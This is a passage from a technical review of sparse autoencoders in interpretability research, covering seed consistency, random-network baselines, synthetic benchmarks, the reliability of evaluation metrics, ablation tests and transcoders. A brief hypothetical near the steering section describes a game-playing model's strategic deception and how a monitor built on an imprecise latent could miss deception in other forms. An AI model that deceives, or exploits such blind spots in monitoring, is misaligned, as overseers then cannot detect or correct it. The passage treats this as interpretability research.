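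The share of latents found in only one SAE falls slowly as more SAEs are trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in the other eight, and the trend suggests that some would remain unmatched however many SAEs one trained. The most frequently active latents tended to appear in every SAE, and the rarest in only one.

Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but many unmatched latents also had accurate descriptions, so the unmatched ones are not just noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher with only that other SAE might never have learned of the country-name latent.

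Two SAEs could differ harmlessly if the model has more features than either SAE has latents and each SAE learns a different subset of the real features. This would fit the low overlap among rare latents. But if each SAE learned a random sample from a fixed list of features, larger dictionaries would overlap more, and Paulo and Belrose found that they overlap less. Incomplete training could explain part of this, since overlap rose with training time and larger dictionaries need more data.

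Feature manifolds are another possible explanation. Three latents spaced 120° apart can reconstruct a whole circle, and so can three others rotated by 60°. The nearest directions in the two sets have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so two SAEs that learned different sets would share none of these latents even though both describe the same circle.

Overlap was also higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, and lower when more latents could be active. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues found much higher overlap in GPT-2 Small, where they used smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a universal list of the model's features. Their results support this for any single dictionary, but they don't rule out that the model has such a list, because the SAE's loss has many local optima and different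 training runs may end in different ones.

### Whether matched latents have the same effect

A high cosine between two latents doesn't guarantee that they are active on the same inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (November 2026) compared the effects of removing each one. The study used two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into one vector per patch. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 latents from each SAE and paired them with latents in the other four.

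For each pair, Li subtracted the first latent's contribution from the activations, ran the remaining layers and recorded how the output changed. Li then did the same with the second latent. The pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

| Setting | Latents in the SAE | Average active latents | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% |
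| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% |

In a fourth setting, which Li had used to develop the test, SAEs with 6,144 latents on DINOv2's layer 11 had a pass rate of 41%. The pass rate was therefore much higher with a dictionary half the size, consistent with Paulo and Belrose's findings in language models.

No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the partners among trained latents, so the test is hard to pass by chance. Similar directions did not guarantee a pass. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7.

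The reason is that errors in several properties add up. Let $c$ be the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine between the two latents' values across all image patches, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. The squared difference between their contributions, as a share of the first one's squared size, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

With equal strengths, $c = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.90$, this is 0.29, above the limit of 0.25 that corresponds to half the size. Raising $\rho$ to 0.95 lowers it to 0.195. The formula describes the layer where the SAE is applied, but it also correctly predicted the result at the output for about 99% of pairs.

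A latent might also fail because the other SAE splits it among several latents, so Li tried to reproduce each removal with up to eight latents from the other SAE, and with a weighted sum of all its latents. Neither helped much. In the third setting, for instance, the weighted sum passed 1,852 times out of 2,560, compared with 1,790 for the single partner. Splitting therefore explains few of the failures, although Li cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which whole subspaces recurred across seeds even when single latents did not.

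In the three settings, only 8%, 33% and 58% of the sampled latents passed with all four other SAEs. For these latents, at least, the effect of removal doesn't depend on which SAE the researcher trained. This is evidence about the SAEs more than about the encoder, which may not use the shared pattern as a unit.

### Changing the training text

If a model has not learned to handle some kind of text, an SAE trained on that text may describe the text better than it describes the model. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected in *FaithfulSAE* that this also makes SAEs depend on the random seed. They had models generate text from only the marker that opens a document, then trained pairs of TopK SAEs on that text with different seeds. They counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of its matched latent in the other SAE.

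For Pythia 2.8B, the SAEs shared 29% of their latents when trained on the model's own text and 23% when trained on text written by the smaller Pythia 1.4B. They shared about 22% when trained on either of two collections of instructions and answers, and 13% when trained on a third, FLAN. The differences were smaller for Pythia 1.4B, with 71% shared for its own text and for each of the first two collections, and 61% for FLAN.

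Training SAEs on a model's own text generally gave less overlap between runs than training them on ordinary web text. In a comparison with two web datasets on five other models, the model's own text gave the lowest overlap in four models and the middle value in the fifth. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is already familiar to these models and more varied than what they write themselves. In Llama 3.1 8B, only about 10% of latents were shared whichever text was used. Incomplete training may be part of the reason, since those SAEs had trained on just 150 million tokens.

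Cho and colleagues also counted latents that were active on more than 10% of random token sequences, which they call fake features. Training on text generated by the model produced fewer of them in five of seven models, which suggests that the training text affects what the latents respond to. The overlap figures, however, compare two seeds on the same text, so they measure how stable an SAE is on each dataset, but not how many latents would reappear if the dataset changed.

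### SAEs on networks with random weights

A stronger check removes what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. A third version was the original model before any training.

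A control experiment used the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred. A token then has no consistent representation, so the latents should be impossible to describe.

The interpretability test used descriptions of the latents written by a language model. A Llama model received a description and texts with some tokens marked, and judged whether those tokens activated the latent. The score is the chance that the Llama model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. For Pythia 6.9B, the scores of trained and randomised models overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. On measures of reconstruction, the trained and randomised models were also much closer to each other than to the control.

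The result was weaker in small models. Pythia 70M scored higher when trained than when randomised, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model.

Random networks can produce describable latents because they keep different inputs apart. Suppose an activation is a sparse sum of features, $x = \sum_i z_i a_i$. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = \sum_i z_i\,(W a_i)$$

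A random network changes the directions that represent the input's features, but the same few features stay active. If the input contains a separate vector for each word, an SAE on a random network can still find a latent for "the". In toy experiments, passing data through a small random network even made the data easier to describe with sparse latents. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of the effect in full-sized models comes from the input and how much from the network.

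Trained and randomised models did differ in how many different tokens a latent responds to. Heap and colleagues measured this using the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models it stayed low, so their latents mostly detected particular tokens.

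High entropy does not prove abstraction, since the control with inconsistent embeddings also had it. High entropy together with an accurate description is more convincing. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing models by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure far better from trained models than from random ones. They suspect that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, are not necessarily sparse in the data.

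The experiment shows that a high average interpretability score can't establish that a model has learned anything. It doesn't show that SAEs fail on trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that reading. An SAE that finds a latent for "the" in a random network has correctly described the activations, but the network has no learned computation that uses this feature.

### Artificial activations with known features

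A language model's true features are unknown, so SAE latents can't be checked against them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, therefore starts with artificial activations. The researchers chose 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and built each activation from about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the number of features and the approximate number active in each activation. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

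| | All features equally frequent | Frequencies vary widely |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% recovered | 43% recovered |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none recovered | 7–9% recovered |
| Explained variance | About 67% for the three that failed | 71% for all four |

With equal frequencies, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information, so the other SAEs or their training caused the failures. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's better result is surprising because the true number of active features varied between inputs, which BatchTopK should handle better.

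In the second version, the most common feature occurred about once in 16 inputs and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for almost 99%, which helps explain how an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing most of the features. But TopK recovered several times as many features as the others at the same explained variance, so explained variance was not enough to tell which dictionary was better.

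The setting also has unusually many active features for its number of dimensions. Twenty active features in 100 dimensions interfere with a typical reading by about 0.45, compared with 0.21 for 100 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. The low recovery rates are therefore not reliable estimates for language models.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger and less crowded test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and 34 active on average. Some features tend to occur together, and most belong to hierarchies in which a child feature can occur only with its parent. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because the researchers assume that real SAEs always have fewer latents than the model has features.

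Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the F1 score (maximum 1) to measure how well each latent detects its best-matching feature. The best SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs, scored about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct answers scored 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. Additivity holds by design in this test, and the probe results show that linear readout works almost perfectly, so curved features or failures of additivity can't explain the SAEs' lower scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs and their training are the bottleneck. The shortage of latents contributes by encouraging hedging, but they regard coping with it as part of the task.

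A stronger encoder did not solve the problem. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstructions but poor latents. With the same features in fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features worse, apparently because they used accidental overlaps between directions to reduce their error. Iterative inference can help when the dictionary is right, but training it together with the dictionary here made reconstruction a misleading measure of latent quality.

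The two groups rank types of SAE differently. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their SAEs on SynthSAEBench, TopK recovered the features best and Matryoshka worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked Matryoshka first, though they did not include plain TopK and found that Matryoshka SAEs had many dead latents when few latents could be active at once. The groups also used different training settings and measures. A recovery rate therefore reflects the training recipe as much as the type of SAE.

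### SAEs with random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that could learn only in part:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random directions, while its thresholds and the decoder learn.
- A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

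The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens. The researchers scored the SAEs on reconstruction and three other tasks. The interpretability task again measured whether a language model can predict a latent's activity from a description. The probing task used the single latent that best detects a concept, such as a profession or a language. In the editing task, they swapped latent values between two inputs to change one fact, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

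In the headline results, random baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs.

No single baseline achieved all of these scores, however. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one. For BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, the full comparison looks like this:

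| | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing scores 0.5 in probing. An edit that does nothing also scores about 0.5, because the editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving others alone. Relative to these baselines, the frozen decoder keeps most of the trained SAE's advantage in probing, but only about a quarter of its advantage in editing. The frozen decoder's directions are not fully random, because the researchers drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations.

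In the other two layers tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama 3 8B, even trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 in editing. One frozen SAE for the Llama layer explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. Because no SAE could edit facts well in these layers, similar editing scores there are weak evidence about the dictionaries.

Across all layers and types, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The baselines come close on some measures, but saying that they match the fully trained SAEs would overstate the results.

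Partial freezing made the least difference to interpretability. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88, and its latents responded to recognisable topics such as measurements or future deadlines. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. This difference makes sense because the test depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and a soft-frozen SAE has a fully trainable encoder.

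### How much a nearly fixed direction can learn

The soft-frozen SAE sounds almost random, but a cosine of 0.8 leaves considerable freedom. Each decoder direction can have the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction of length one perpendicular to it. The total length is one because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Training can choose $u$ freely.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature's direction lying within reach of any latent is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out an exact match, but a latent can still learn to represent the feature imperfectly. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given feature, whereas a soft-frozen latent can reach about 0.6. With 100 other features active, the typical interference is 0.21, well below a signal of 0.6.

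The researchers also tried tighter limits. The table includes the largest learned component each limit allows, and its last row shows a fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
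| 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues point out that probing and editing stay fairly stable down to a limit of 0.95. The last row suggests different explanations for the two. Within measurement noise, probing doesn't depend on the learned component, because with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will often correlate with the concept. Editing improves greatly once the decoder can learn a component of just 0.31. The soft-frozen SAE's editing score is therefore evidence that a small learned component is enough for editing, not that random directions are enough.

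Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after watching a JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training, the SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most decoder directions had barely moved. After 10%, the directions' cosine similarities with their starting values were still concentrated near 0.8. The researchers see this as a sign of "lazy training", in which small adjustments to random directions account for most of the SAE's performance.

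If trained latents keep part of their starting direction, comparing seeds may undercount the features they share. Suppose two SAEs learn exactly the same $u$ from different starting points, and the learned component of each latent is 0.6. Their latents then have a cosine of only about $0.6^2 = 0.36$, well below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required to count a pair as shared. The learned component would have to be about 0.84 to reach that threshold. Some unmatched latents could therefore contain the same learned feature, mixed with different remnants of their starting directions. The rise in overlap with longer training is consistent with this, but nobody has shown how many pairs it affects.

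### How reliable the scores are

Two SAEs with similar scores may be equally good, or the measure may be unable to tell them apart. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined whether the measures in SAEBench, including the three that Korznikov and colleagues used, can distinguish better SAEs from worse ones.

Chanin evaluated the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds, so any difference between the scores was measurement noise. He used the spread to calculate how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be trustworthy.

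| Measure | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.035 |
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.004 |
| Interpretability | 0.016 |
| Editing | 0.004 |

The gap of 0.03 in probing between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder is below Chanin's threshold for the five datasets that Korznikov and colleagues used, and it was not significant in their own test with three training runs. The gap of 0.17 in editing is far above the threshold. The soft-frozen SAE's lead of 0.01 in editing also exceeds the threshold, but the threshold doesn't include variation between separately trained SAEs, whose scores varied by 0.04 to 0.05, so this lead is not evidence that the soft-frozen SAE is better at editing.

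Next, Chanin followed SAEs through training and found that two other SAEBench measures got worse over time. Both measures involve removing latents associated with a concept and checking how this affects probes. With 500 latents removed, an almost untrained SAE scored better than the finished one. Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

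The third check used SynthSAEBench, where the true feature directions are known. Across 35 SAEs, probing scores tended to rise with the similarity between the dictionary and the true directions, with rank correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.9. One of the two removal measures, at its standard setting, had no correlation with this similarity. On the other, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The interpretability and editing measures require real text or a real language model, so nobody has checked them against known features in this way.

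Even a mediocre dictionary can score almost perfectly on probing. With 16 latents per probe, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average cosine between their latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin recommends the version of probing with 113 datasets, which had the least noise and separated different SAEs best. Running the frozen baselines on those datasets would show whether the small gap in probing is real.

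This audit strengthens the case that standard scores can't validate an SAE's latents. It also weakens the inference that SAEs with similar scores have similar dictionaries. If a measure can hardly separate good SAEs from mediocre ones, a partly random SAE may score about as well as a trained one mainly because the measure is weak, rather than because the trained one has learned little.

### Expert labels and random directions

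In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) found a much larger gap. Shen used an SAE with 65,536 latents on Llama 3.1 8B to find medical concepts in descriptions of planned clinical trials. For comparison, Shen repeated the procedure with the entries of the activation vector and with an equally large set of random directions.

The first test used 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy, that experts had marked in the entry requirements of 1,000 clinical trials. For each attribute, Shen chose the best single latent or direction on half of the trials and scored it on the other half. In the second test, a probe selected latents or directions, a language model named them, and another model tried to identify the passages that activated them using only the names.

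| | SAE | Random directions | Activation entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes detected (F1 above 0.5) | 58 | 19 | 5 |
| Names that passed | 46% | 20% | 25% |
| Names that passed a harder test, with weakly activating passages | 25% | 4% | 7% |

Yet the SAE had little advantage over random directions in predicting whether a trial would be completed. A probe can combine many directions, so the information it needs can be spread across them. The other tests require a single latent to match a concept, and the SAE's training made a difference on those tests.

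Shen's baseline is weaker than those of Korznikov and colleagues because neither its encoder nor its decoder was trained. Shen's tests are also more specific. They measure whether a latent matches an expert's label or a name that holds up on new passages, instead of averaging accuracy over easy examples. The two studies are therefore compatible. Training an SAE yields latents that are easier to name than fully random directions, but partly trained SAEs can score close to fully trained ones on standard metrics.

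Shen's comparison doesn't show whether the concepts come from the model. Words such as "pregnant" appear in the text, and Heap and colleagues found that SAEs can learn latents for particular tokens even from a random network. An SAE trained on a randomised copy of Llama might therefore detect some of the same attributes. Testing such an SAE on the 167 attributes would separate what the model has learned from what any network would preserve.

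## Whether the model computes with the features found

A latent can appear in every training run and match an expert's label even if the model's later layers never use it. Apollo Research argues that any method that studies one layer's activations in isolation has this problem, because some of the structure in the activations plays no role in the model's computation, and some of the computation's structure doesn't show up in any single layer's activations. Apollo's researchers concede that this argument isn't conclusive, and they support it mainly with examples.

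### A curve that the model ignores

Suppose a model receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and computes $|x| + 2y$. One part of the model handles $x$ and another handles $y$. In the data, every pair lies on a circle of radius 1, but the trained weights don't encode the circle.

An SAE trained on these pairs will learn the circle. If only one latent can be active at a time, the SAE needs 32 latents to reconstruct every point to within 0.1, and each latent will represent a short arc. But the model does nothing special with any arc. It uses the same steps to return 2.2 for $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, which lies on the circle, and 0.8 for $(0.6,\ 0.1)$, which doesn't. If the data had formed a spiral, the SAE would have learned a different dictionary, even with the model's weights unchanged.

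Activations are transformed inputs, so they contain many regularities of the training text, whether or not the model uses those regularities. Apollo concludes that a full description of the activations could be harder to find than a full description of what the model does.

Stefan Heimersheim, in a post that asks whether SAEs find the model's own features, gives a more realistic case. Imagine a language model trained on a large text collection without Wikipedia, and an SAE trained on that model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia. He expects the SAE to learn latents for Wikipedia's citation format or its neutral style, although the model never had a reason to set aside directions for them. Training the SAE on the model's own training text would not fully solve this, because a concept can be common in that text without the model using it. (He doesn't mind the opposite error, where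 an SAE misses a feature because its training text lacks the concept.)

### Ten neurons that compute one number

Apollo's other main example is a layer that computes more than it passes on. A layer of ReLU neurons can't square a number exactly, but ten neurons can approximate $x^2$ closely. For $x$ between 0 and 1, one way to do it is

$$x^2 \approx 0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.2\sum_{j=1}^{9} \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.1j)$$

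Each neuron switches on when $x$ passes its threshold, and the error is at most 0.0025. The layer's activation has ten entries, but the next layer receives only their weighted sum, a projection onto the direction $w = (0.1,\ 0.2,\ \dots,\ 0.2)$. Raising the second neuron's activation and lowering the third's by the same amount leaves this sum unchanged. There are nine independent changes to the activation that leave the sum unchanged.

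If $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 64% of the variance in the activations lies along $w$. The other 36% has no effect on the next layer, but an SAE's reconstruction loss counts errors there just as heavily. As $x$ rises, the activation moves along a path that bends whenever another neuron switches on, so an SAE will tend to learn latents for stretches of this path, such as "$x$ is around 0.3", rather than a latent for $x^2$.

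The missing information is easy to find outside the activations. One commenter pointed out that the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each neuron, is a multiple of $w$ for every input. One can also read $w$ directly from the next layer's weights, which are a single row.

### Eighty thousand circuits in one layer

That shortcut is unavailable when many such circuits share neurons. Apollo imagines a layer with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions and writes the results to a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. Each function uses ten neurons, so each neuron takes part in 20 functions on average. This can work if few of the functions are needed on any one input.

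The output weights can carry at most 10,000 independent directions out of the layer, so at least 30,000 of its 40,000 dimensions have no effect on anything later. The 80,000 results share the remaining dimensions, at most 10,000, in superposition. To find the direction that matters for one function, a researcher would need to know where in the residual stream its result goes, which is no longer obvious from the weights.

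An SAE on the neurons would split each function's ten-dimensional subspace into several latents. These would activate on the right texts, so their top examples might look convincing. Researchers would see the problem only when they traced the circuit and found many latents with complicated connections to the next layer, where the model has one direction with a simple connection.

A commenter replied that such latents would still be active whenever the model needs the function, and tentatively doubted that these artefacts crowd out other latents in real SAEs. The example is hypothetical, as are the choice between "blue square" and separate colours and shapes, and the animals whose directions are mixtures of attributes. These examples illustrate errors an SAE could make, but not how often it makes them.

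### Steering and ablation as a test

The usual reply to Apollo is that researchers can check which latents matter by strengthening a latent (steering) or removing it (ablation) and seeing whether the model's output changes as expected. If nothing changes, the latent probably describes structure that the model doesn't use. A reliable test would also help researchers develop better methods, because they could try more powerful ways of finding features and discard those that find only unused structure.

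Apollo answers that a direction close to the right one would also have an effect. In the $x^2$ example, a latent that points along the fifth neuron has a cosine of 0.33 with $w$, so raising it by 1 raises the output by 0.2. Even a random direction in ten dimensions has a typical cosine of 0.32 with $w$. Almost any latent would therefore pass a causal test, though none is the quantity the model computes.

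In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions have much smaller effects, so passing the test is stronger evidence. But the test still can't distinguish a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 from an exact match. Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen SAEs could edit facts about as well as trained ones, which suggests that editing doesn't need accurate directions.

Heimersheim explains why it could matter if a latent only approximates a feature the model uses. Suppose an SAE trained on a model playing the strategy games Civilization and Risk finds a latent for "strategic deception", but the model's deception comes from a feature for power dynamics and it has no separate feature for strategic deception. The deceptive moves in those two games just happen to cluster along one direction. Steering with the latent might well work, because it overlaps with the power-dynamics direction.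 But someone who used it to monitor the model elsewhere would miss deception that takes another form.

He proposes a stricter test in which a researcher must tell five real latents from five made-up ones with similar properties. The researcher may look at the weights and individual prompts but not the dataset. This is possible in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, because the weights are visibly arranged around the features. There is some theoretical reason to expect the same in larger models, since toy models that compute in superposition treat feature directions differently from arbitrary ones, for instance by suppressing noise around them.

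### What removing a latent does to the output

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of latents' effects. It tests whether removing the same latent in different contexts changes the output in the same way, using ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs with about 65,000 latents each, all on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

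They selected latents for two kinds of task. The factual kind concerned which country a city is in. The other kind required the model to use information from the prompt, by copying from a sequence of random words, looking up a label, completing a rule about invented creatures ("every storpist is a stopin") or translating a word after a few examples. For the prompt-based tasks, they kept latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples, which left 4 to 78 latents for each combination of task and SAE.

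Removing all the latents selected for a prompt-based task lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, and always lowered it more than removing the same number of randomly chosen latents with similar activity. With the TopK SAE, removing nine selected latents cut accuracy on the label task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing random controls cut it to 93.6% on average. The effect was smallest for the ReLU SAE on the copying task, where accuracy fell to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls. The selected latents are therefore causally relevant as a group, but the test doesn't show that each one is needed.

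Hoang and colleagues then removed latents one at a time, in up to 64 contexts each, and recorded how the model's scores for all possible next tokens changed. They compared the full reconstruction with the reconstruction minus one latent, so that the SAE's reconstruction error would not be mistaken for the latent's effect. The table gives totals across the three SAEs and counts a latent once for each task it was selected for.

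| Pattern of effects across contexts | Prompt-based tasks | City and country |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 | 25 |
| Opposite directions, or several separate ones | 0 | 26 |
| A few dimensions | 3 | 2,032 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 2,589 |
| No defined pattern | 159 | 5,960 |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

Another 8,750 latents for the factual task had a measurable effect in fewer than eight contexts, too few to classify.

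These results are a problem for steering, because a researcher who strengthens a latent usually expects the same change everywhere, and only about one latent in 400 on the factual task produced one. Knowing that a latent has a clear description and a real causal effect is evidently not enough to predict what an intervention on it will do.

These results are weaker evidence about whether the latents are the model's own units. A feature that helps the model copy a word should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so a genuine unit of computation could have diffuse effects on the output. An SAE latent that mixes several of the model's features could produce the same pattern. Telling these cases apart would require looking at what the next few layers read, before the effects spread across the vocabulary. A May 2026 note from Anthropic, *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features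 Will Steer Model Behavior*, took a step in this direction.

### Certifying the whole reconstruction

One can also test the dictionary as a whole by replacing the activation with its reconstruction and running the rest of the model. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn this into a formal guarantee. Let $R(M)$ be the model's average loss on new text, and $R(h)$ its loss when it has to use the reconstruction, restricted to latents that were active on a separate sample of text. They prove that

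$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average change in loss caused by the reconstruction, $\eta$ is the chance that a new text needs a latent outside the restricted set, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. Since researchers can only estimate these quantities, the full certificate adds terms for sampling error, which shrink as the sample grows. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call an SAE faithful in their sense if the certificate is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens.

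For Llama 3 8B, uniform guessing has a loss of 16.97 bits per token, and the intact model has a loss of 5.29. The last column gives the value the certificate approaches as the amount of test data grows without limit.

| Layer of the SAE | Loss with the reconstruction | Same top prediction as the model | Limit of the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 bits | 1% | 26.3 bits |
| 16 | 10.7 bits | 18% | 17.05 bits |
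| 20 | 8.7 bits | 36% | 12.5 bits |
| 30 | 6.2 bits | 67% | 7.2 bits |

In Llama, SAEs at layer 16 and earlier can't pass, however much data one collects. SAEs at later layers did better because their reconstructions were more accurate and the remaining layers amplified the errors less. The bad results for the early layers may be partly due to the set-up, which kept only the 64 strongest latents regardless of the rule the SAE used in training. In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer made little difference.

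The standard for passing is very low. The loss with the reconstruction is roughly the model's own loss plus $\epsilon$, so the limit of the certificate is roughly $R(M) + 2\epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$. If new texts never needed a latent outside the restricted set, an SAE for Llama could pass even if its reconstruction raised the loss by up to about 5.8 bits per token, enough to divide the typical probability of the right token by more than 50. At layer 16 the reconstruction raises the loss by 5.4 bits, and the SAE narrowly fails only because about 5% of new texts need such a latent, which adds 0.9 bits to the limit. The SAE at layer 20 passes even though its reconstruction changes the model's top prediction on most tokens.

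Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also shuffled the dictionary, so that each latent kept its value but was paired with another latent's direction. The loss rose sharply in all three models they tested. This shows that the pairing of values and directions matters, but as they note, it would also matter in a dictionary that nobody could interpret. They limit their claim to predictive behaviour and make no claim about whether individual latents are meaningful. Simply copying the activation entry by entry would do better than any SAE on this kind of test.

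### Training on more than one layer

If activations alone don't contain enough information, training can use more of the model. The smallest change is the end-to-end SAE, which has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary SAE, but is trained by comparing the model's final predictions with and without the reconstruction instead of comparing activations. The first tests, in 2024, used GPT-2 Small.

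An end-to-end SAE should solve the simple $x^2$ example. Errors in the nine directions that don't affect the next layer no longer add to the loss, so one latent along $w$ is enough. It won't reliably solve the circle example, because the model uses $x$ and $y$, and latents for short arcs preserve both while keeping few latents active. A single "blue square" latent is also still sparser than separate "blue" and "square" latents, whichever of them the later layers use. An SAE trained only to match the model's output can also reproduce that output through a different computation in the later layers.

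A transcoder replaces a layer of neurons in the model. It learns to predict the layer's output from its input using a few active latents, so each latent describes a step of computation, including what triggers it and what it adds to the output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can also contribute to the outputs of all later layers. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used this version on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, to trace which concepts the model represents when it adds numbers or has just written the first line of a poem.

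A crosscoder learns one set of latents for several layers. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for every layer, so a feature that persists through the model needs only one latent.

Transcoders and crosscoders have much of the same problem. If a layer only rotates the circle, a transcoder can predict the rotated arcs from the original ones, and a crosscoder can give each arc one latent with two directions, so both will still describe the data in arcs. Nothing in their training favours separating colour from shape. Transcoders should help somewhat with $x^2$, because they are trained to predict the layer's output and can skip the unused directions. But an ordinary transcoder builds its prediction from ReLU latents, so it needs several of them to approximate the curve, just as the model needed several neurons. Apollo's researchers accept these points and see both methods as steps in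 the right direction that fall short in their current form.

One could also penalise the number of connections between latents in different layers, or the number of latents with a large estimated effect on the output. This targets the model's features more directly, since Apollo defines them as the ones that give the simplest causal graph. But a researcher who tried to make such estimated effects sparse in a related project called the training very brittle.

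### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from a trained model's weights, which are the same for every input and contain the model's whole computation. The aim is to write the weights as a sum of simple parts, only a few of which the model needs on any given input.

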